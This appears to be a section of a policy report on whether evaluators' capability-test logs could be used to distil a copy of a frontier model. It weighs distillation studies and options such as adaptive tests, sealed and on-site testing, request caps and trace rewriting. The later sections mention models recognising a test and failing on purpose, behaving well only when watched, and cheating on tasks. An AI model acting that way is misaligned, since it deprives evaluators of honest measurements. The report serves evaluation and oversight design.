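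A specialised test would supply more examples in its own field. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on CAISI's 285 hacking challenges, or about 200 successful transcripts if each challenge gets one attempt. The whole index would yield fewer successful coding transcripts, even from a model that succeeds on 70% of tasks.

The log is very small for training a model to match another across a broad range of tasks. DeepSeek used about 690 times as many examples as the 1,159 that would remain at the higher success rate, and its smaller student models still scored well below R1 on science questions.

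### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have trained a student on the log of a real capability evaluation. The closest is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), who studied how much a model gains from training on test questions, or on rewritten versions that require the same solution, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning on these questions, much as it would in an evaluation, then trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on that output.

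The team split each benchmark in half, trained the student on one half and tested it on both, with eight attempts at every question. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries, 125 examples raised the score by about 20 points. The gain was about the same on the half the student had not seen, and rewritten questions worked as well as the originals. Reasoning from a better teacher raised the score further.

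The improvement did not extend to TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. That is weak evidence that the student learned nothing general, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective before training, guessing would give about 24%, and a test that is far too hard for a student can't show a modest improvement. However, similarity of subject alone did not produce the gain on MuSR. When the team trained the student on the most similar texts in its original training data, which weren't versions of the test questions, its MuSR score barely changed.

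The effects were smaller on the other two benchmarks. With 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, the student gained 11.5 points on the puzzles it had seen and 6.5 on the others. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on the original questions added 17 points on the seen half and only 2 on the unseen half. Training on rewritten questions added 9 and 7 points respectively. The student seems to have partly memorised the original programming answers, and to have learned something it could apply to new problems from the variety in the rewritten ones.

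Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, turned test answers into training data in nearly the way described above. They gave Qwen3-32B science and engineering questions, some of them from the MMLU-Pro test, and let it try each MMLU-Pro question four times. They then graded the answers and kept the first correct one for each question that four variants of the teacher could all answer. (Their main interest was whether a teacher's attitude to harm passes to its students through such answers. It often did.)

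After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on these answers, its score rose from 36.5% to 54.8% on held-out science and engineering questions, and from 38.5% to 55.3% on MMLU-Pro's other subjects. Its scores on GPQA-Diamond and an instruction-following test changed by only a few points, and neither change was statistically significant.

The large gain on MMLU-Pro may come mainly from the student learning to state its answers in the expected form, because Tang and Yen mark an answer as wrong if their program can't read it. Li and colleagues measured 56.5% on the whole test for the same student without any training. Tang and Yen's Granite student, which started at 60.2% on the held-back questions, gained only about two points.

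### Higher scores without wider ability

Training on test items can raise a score in several ways. The simplest is memorisation, where the student recalls the answer to a question it has already seen. The student can also learn the answer format, as Qwen2.5-7B may have done, or the pattern the test's author used to write the questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates learning the pattern with school mathematics. A model that has seen three such problems may still have to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern.

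Holding back half the questions protects against memorisation but not against the other two effects, because the unseen questions have the same format and author. Detecting those effects requires a different test of the same ability, at a suitable difficulty.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on general reasoning examples, with and without a stronger model's answers to half of the questions in six tests. Including those answers raised the average score by 8.8 points.

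Mixing the log into a larger training set might weaken the effect. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further training on fresh data reduced the benefit of having seen a mathematics test, though it tested only models with at most 344 million weights. But Spiesberger and colleagues measured a gain of 10 to 11 points on unseen MuSR questions when only about four in every 10,000 training items were rewritten test questions.

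Removing the test questions from the training data may not be enough to prevent inflated scores. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on GPQA questions and had it answer ordinary, unrelated instructions. A small Qwen student trained on those answers scored 31.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The student scored 26.3% when its teacher hadn't trained on GPQA, the same as before training. The difference is only ten questions, so it could be luck.

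The same experiment gave a clearer result on the larger ARC-Challenge test, where the student scored 57.3% with the specially trained teacher and 49.2% with the ordinary one. Here the specially trained teacher had trained on practice questions, not the test itself, so some of the student's gain may be real knowledge.

A student trained on an evaluator's log could therefore look like a much better copy than it is, especially if the evaluator tests it on the same tasks. Even without this problem, a matching score is limited evidence of a good copy. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that two models with the same score may fail on different inputs and use tools differently. Relying on the score might lead the teacher's owner to overestimate its loss and a government to overestimate how capable the student is.

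### The case that a log is enough

Training on a thousand good examples has dramatically changed a strong student model's results, and a single evaluation run can produce that many. Evaluators also pay experts to write hard, varied tasks with reliable grading, so someone copying the model doesn't have to search for good questions.

Logs also accumulate across model versions. If an evaluator ran the index on five successive versions of a model that each solved 70% of the tasks, and kept every correct repeat, it would have about 9,600 examples. About 5,400 would be agentic transcripts, more than twice as many as the DiscoveryRSI agent trained on. Many evaluators also test several companies' models, and a copier can train on outputs from more than one of them.

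However, the five logs would contain answers to the same 1,656 tasks unless the tests changed. The well-known small training sets also relied on student models that were already strong in mathematics. Someone who only wants to copy careful reasoning can get it from open models.

The argument is much stronger for an ability that open models lack. Hacking may be such an ability, although nobody has published a test of how much a student model gains from training on a few hundred successful hacking transcripts.

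### Why a log may be far too little

Developers who wanted broad improvement used hundreds of thousands of examples, and the largest alleged campaigns involved far more requests than any evaluation. If each agentic attempt takes 50 requests, a run of the index takes 0.6% as many requests as Anthropic attributes to MiniMax and about 0.05% as many as it attributes to Alibaba. It is hard to see why Alibaba would have sent so many requests if a few thousand outputs were enough.

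Test prompts are also narrow. About 40% of the 1,656 usable tasks in the index are workflows in simulated office software. The students in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues and by Tang and Yen improved mainly on the test they had trained for. *ZGCM-1* reports that training only on agentic transcripts can even make a student worse at using its tools, and that mixing in general instruction data gave much better results.

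But a company may have taken far more outputs than it needed, and a copier doesn't have to get everything from an evaluator's log. *OffSeeker* added some open datasets to its transcripts so that the student would keep its other abilities. Anyone could do the same with an evaluator's log, which would then only need to supply what the open data lacked. So the argument that the log is too small is convincing for matching the model broadly, but much less so for copying one dangerous skill.

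### What the counts leave out

A third position is that the number of outputs is the wrong thing to argue about. Results from Li and colleagues support this well. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 10,000 examples spread evenly over a dozen subjects, and it did worse on all four of their tests than the same model trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random. On MATH500, it scored 55.7% against 57.8%. Both sets came from the same teacher, so a poor choice of prompts more than cancelled out a tenfold advantage in number. (The model went through the smaller set ten times and the larger one six times, which may have contributed slightly.) An evaluation suite that covers many fields evenly, to be fair to every model, might be similarly weak when used as training data.

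The student can matter even more. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 students of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, before and after training on teachers' reasoning. In most cases the students got worse. They could already reason fairly well, and imitating another model's solutions damaged that ability. Earlier comparisons often tested students only after distillation, which hid the decline.

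The format of the transcripts also affects how useful they are for training a copy. *ZGCM-1* reports that agents performed substantially worse when the tools and message formats in their training data didn't match those they used later. An evaluator's transcripts come from its own scaffold, so a copier with different tools would have to convert them first or accept a weaker copy.

The number of outputs still matters when these other factors are fixed. Li and colleagues' Llama student kept improving as they added more randomly chosen examples. A company that sells access can also count requests and tokens, but it can't see who will train on the outputs or how strong the student is. It would learn more by counting successful transcripts in a single field that show the model's reasoning.

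## Ways to test with fewer usable outputs

An evaluator can reassure a model's owner by reducing the number of successful transcripts it could leave with. It can run fewer tasks, run them where it can't copy the outputs, accept limits on what it requests and keeps, or accept outputs that make poor training data. Each option also removes some of the evidence for the evaluator's conclusion.

### Item response theory

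Many tasks in a large test reveal little about a particular model, because the model is almost certain to pass them or almost certain to fail them. Item response theory, the school-testing method behind CAISI's combined scores, helps an evaluator find the tasks worth running. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty *b* on the same scale. The chance of success is

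$$P=\sigma(\theta-b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 2 units higher, it succeeds 88% of the time, and if it is 3 units higher, 95%. Each attempt provides *P*(1 − *P*) units of information about θ, and the standard error of the estimated ability is

$$SE(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum P(1-P)}}$$

An attempt at a well-matched task provides 0.25 units of information, while an attempt at a task 3 difficulty units too easy or too hard provides only 0.045. To reduce the standard error to 0.3, an evaluator needs about 45 attempts at well-matched tasks, 106 at tasks 2 difficulty units off, or 246 at tasks 3 difficulty units off.

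The evaluator estimates each task's difficulty from earlier models' results. More complex versions of the theory also account for lucky guesses and for how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ATLAS, calibrated on the results of more than 3,000 models. It starts with a question of medium difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after every answer. It then picks the next question at random from the five that would give the most information. The test ends when the standard error falls below a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500.

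On HellaSwag, a set of 5,600 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, ATLAS estimated models' full scores from an average of 41 questions, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. Choosing 100 questions at random gave an average error of 2.4 points. On TruthfulQA, another of the five question sets, 48 adaptively chosen questions did slightly worse than 100 random ones. Adaptive selection therefore needed roughly half as many questions as random sampling for similar accuracy. The rest of the reduction from 5,600 came from accepting an error of about two points.

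A test can also use fewer questions by stopping once the ranking is clear. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) reports that this takes 32% fewer questions than an adaptive test of fixed length. But *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening tests and found no reduction that is always safe. Comparing two closely matched models may still take almost the full test.

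### Shorter tests for agents

Asking fewer multiple-choice questions does little to prevent copying, because the answers contain so little text. Running fewer agentic tasks helps more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight benchmarks, seven of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and kept only the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30% to 70% of the time. One benchmark had just four such tasks. Across the other seven, the rule reduced the total from 1,006 tasks to 373, a cut of 63%.

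The shorter tests ranked agents much as the full tests did, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 even for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga estimates that in the worst setting, the shorter tests put about 10% of pairs of agents in the wrong order. That estimate uses whichever selection method did best on each benchmark, so the error rate may be higher with the 30–70% rule alone.

The shorter tests were much worse at predicting absolute scores. At best, they explained 90% of the variation in full scores when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability, which would include whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

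The same 63% cut would leave about 375 of the 1,016 agentic tasks in the Intelligence Index. A model that solved half of them would produce about 190 successful transcripts, compared with 305 to 711 in the full set. The loss to a copier might be smaller than the drop in transcripts, because tasks that divide strong agents are probably too hard for a weaker student, and Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately selected questions their student couldn't solve.

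Someone must first run the full test on other agents, ideally about fifteen. These can use open models, so this step requires no outputs from the closed one. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses earlier agents' transcripts as well as their scores to choose tasks for testing a new software agent.

### What a short test can miss

A developer can prepare more easily for a short test than for a long one. Training a model on 20 tasks it would otherwise fail raises its score by 2 points on a test of 1,006 tasks, but by more than 5 on a test of 373. Anyone with the earlier results can also work out which tasks the 30–70% rule will keep. Random selection makes the tasks harder to predict, and in ATLAS the tests given to different models shared only 11–23% of their questions. But as Ling and colleagues point out, giving models different questions makes the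 results harder to compare and reproduce.

Short tests also tend to be less accurate for new models, which are the ones governments most want to test. When Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on models released before May 2024, its average error on a set of science questions was 4.4 points for later models, compared with 3.2 points when they used a random mix of old and new models.

A test may have too few tasks of the right difficulty for a strong model, as METR and AISI have found. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests how well coding agents repair security flaws, generates new tasks when the existing ones provide little information about the agents.

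The 30–70% rule also excludes the hardest tasks, which do little to improve a ranking but can matter most for safety. It would have excluded The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, when no model had yet completed it. A government using the rule would then have missed Mythos Preview's first complete attack.

Asking 41 well-chosen questions cannot replace the thousands of attempts needed to rule out rare misbehaviour. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that adaptive testing works on highly varied safety benchmarks, but a precise estimate of a model's overall safety does not rule out rare failures.

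### Sealed testing

An evaluator can run every task and still take away almost nothing if the outputs never leave the computer. This requires a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its data even from the machine's operator. A test would work roughly like this:

1. The developer supplies the encrypted model, and the evaluator supplies encrypted tasks and a grading program.
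2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the code it has loaded. Each side checks that this matches the code both have approved, then releases its decryption key.
3. The model attempts the tasks, and the grading program scores them.
4. Only the agreed results leave the environment.

Two thousand pass-or-fail grades fit into 250 bytes, while the 1,000 examples in s1 contain 4.7 million tokens. The two sides should agree on the format of the results in advance, because someone could write a grading program that hides text in a score with thousands of decimal places.

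*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that sealed testing could prove that the evaluator tested the same model the company uses. This can make the result more credible than one from an evaluator who sends requests to the company's service and has to trust that it runs the same model.

The hardware may not be ready for tests between rival countries. Nvidia's chips already offer a form of this protection, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. If the evaluating government hosted the machine and broke in, it would get the model's weights, a far greater loss to the developer than a few thousand transcripts. If the developer hosted the machine, it might break in and read the private tasks.

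In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call trusted execution environments the most promising way to protect such data, but add that it was unknown whether these environments could handle models with billions of weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought such tools needed to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale. Newer chips may have solved some of these problems. A long hacking test would still be awkward, because the whole simulated network would have to run inside the sealed environment.

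### What grades alone hide

Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and the evaluator sees only the grades. If the model refused 40 tasks, it solved half of those it tried. If it found 10 of the answers online, it solved only 20 tasks on its own. It may also have recognised the test and failed some tasks on purpose, so it could be capable of passing many more than 30.

Transcripts help an evaluator tell these cases apart, though deliberate failure can be hard to spot even with the reasoning trace. Charnock and colleagues note that transcripts can also help show whether good behaviour is genuine or a response to being tested. Apollo raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might be such a response.

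The grading program could report refusals, crashes and attempts to reach the internet as separate categories. This would add very little data, but someone would have to anticipate each category. Kapoor and colleagues found the fault in one of their scaffolds only by searching the transcripts. A language model inside the sealed environment could look for unexpected behaviour, but both sides would have to trust it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers an evaluator model that both countries trust, and says it would depend on favourable progress in AI.

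### On-site testing

Evaluators can also run their tests and read the transcripts at the developer's premises, then leave with only scores and notes. They might remember a new attack technique, but they could not memorise enough text to train a student model.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing to remote testing in principle but call it "currently unfeasible". Governments may see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty and suspect them of spying, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell suggest voluntary visits in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues propose letting only some members of an audit team see certain material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. For material too sensitive to show even those members, they suggest summaries written by AI.

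The inspectors wouldn't need to read every transcript. If at least 5% of a model's successes involve cheating, a random sample of 60 successful transcripts has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The inspectors should draw the sample themselves, since the company might otherwise choose the cleanest transcripts. They would also need a way to confirm that the model on the company's machines is the one the company deploys.

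### Request caps

If the evaluator can still see the outputs, the company can limit how many it provides. A reasonable cap depends on the precision the evaluator needs. Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of five percentage points for a model that solves about half of its tasks. By the formula used earlier for CAISI's scores, that takes 100 tasks. At 50 requests per attempt, the cap would be 5,000 requests. Trying two more scaffolds would raise it to 15,000, and a 20% allowance for crashed runs would bring it to 18,000.

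With a cap of *C* requests and *r* requests per attempt, the best standard error the evaluator can achieve is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,r}{C}}$$

The table shows what this means for a cap of 5,000 requests and a model that succeeds half the time.

| Kind of task | Requests per attempt | Attempts allowed | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 |
| Software repair | 50 | 100 | 5.0 |
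| Long hacking task | 300 | 16 | 12.5 |

A cap on requests therefore hurts agentic tests most, but someone copying the model could use the same 5,000 requests to collect five times as many reasoning traces as the second version of s1 needed. A cap on tokens also hurts agentic tests. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The company could instead limit the number of distinct tasks in each field. Agents usually resend the whole record of an attempt with every request, so the company can tell which requests belong to the same attempt. With a limit of 100 hacking tasks and one attempt at each, a model that solves half of them would give the evaluator 50 successful transcripts. The limit would rule out most of the repeated attempts evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance.

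The cap could also rise in stages. The evaluator would begin with 100 tasks and get more only if the score was too close to the danger threshold to tell which side the model was on. The two sides would have to agree on the stopping rule beforehand, because checking the score repeatedly increases the chance of a false result. Testing a model very close to the threshold could still take thousands of tasks.

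### Retention and logging

An evaluator might promise to delete its transcripts after grading them. That would leave a copier with nothing, but nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the available safeguards, though a company may find one hard to enforce against a foreign government. Deletion also prevents anyone from regrading the attempts if someone later discovers a new kind of cheating. The parties could instead keep an encrypted archive that opens only with both sides' keys, but this works only if the evaluator never held an unencrypted copy.

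Technical limits can make it harder to copy a model unnoticed. Tlaie and Farrell list systematic querying of an evaluation service as a threat that even an unskilled attacker could pose. They recommend restricting the kinds of queries a service accepts and limiting its bandwidth. Bandwidth limits would protect weights much better than outputs. At about four bytes per token, the s1 training set would be less than 20 megabytes, while the weights of a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes.

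Tlaie and Farrell also recommend logs that reveal any later change. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. With such logs, the company can count for itself what the evaluator took, but a full log also lets it see the test questions and train on them. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming. A third party could instead hold a log of only the time, size and fingerprint of each request. That would be enough to enforce a cap, but not to show whether the requests were for testing or for building a training set.

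### Altered outputs

A company can also change the outputs an evaluator sees so that they make worse training data. Ding and colleagues developed a method called PART that rewrites a model's reasoning traces but not its final answers. It removes first-person remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that led to it. A small language model does the rewriting, which adds about 4% to the computation.

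The method exploits the large weight changes that supervised fine-tuning makes when the student assigns a token low probability. Ding and colleagues found that the student kept assigning low probabilities to these remarks during training, so the remarks probably had more influence than their content warranted. Moving the conclusions earlier causes a different problem, because the student has to learn to state a result before working it out.

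The table shows the students' average scores on four tests of mathematics, coding and science.

| Student | Training examples | Original traces, % | Rewritten traces, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17,000 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.7 |
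| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 |

Every student did worse with the rewritten traces. Collecting more of them didn't make up for the loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on 114,000 rewritten traces than on 17,000 originals. For one student, the rewriting may have removed nearly all the benefit of distillation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.9% on MATH500 after training on rewritten traces, and NaturalThoughts reported 69.7% for the same model without further training.

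The strongest student, a 32-billion-weight model, lost much less. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, still well above the 26.7% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for the chat version of that model before they trained it. A capable copier could therefore still learn a lot from the rewritten traces, and might also use an open model to turn them back into ordinary reasoning.

In a survey with 31 completed questionnaires, readers rated the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals in most comparisons, and clearly preferred them to summaries. But they were judging how much information the traces contained. An evaluator may be looking for signs that the model knows it is being tested or plans to fail on purpose, and a rewriter that removes first-person remarks could remove those signs.

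Evaluators can also object that they are no longer testing the model the company deploys. PART doesn't change the final answers, so it shouldn't affect scores on ordinary questions. But Ding and colleagues describe two other methods that could lower the model's test scores. One changes the probabilities from which the model picks each token, and the other trains the model further to make its outputs harder to learn from. Detecting a three-point drop would take about 900 to 2,800 tasks with each version of the model, altered and unaltered, so checking that the alteration is harmless could require more outputs than the original test.

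If the company altered the outputs for all its customers, the evaluator would be testing the deployed product. A government might still worry about an unaltered version that the company uses internally or that someone could steal.

Rewriting also works poorly on agentic transcripts. A program can rephrase the reasoning between an agent's steps, but changing a command or putting its result before it would make the record false. A rewritten transcript of a successful network attack would still contain the working commands, which a copier would probably want most.
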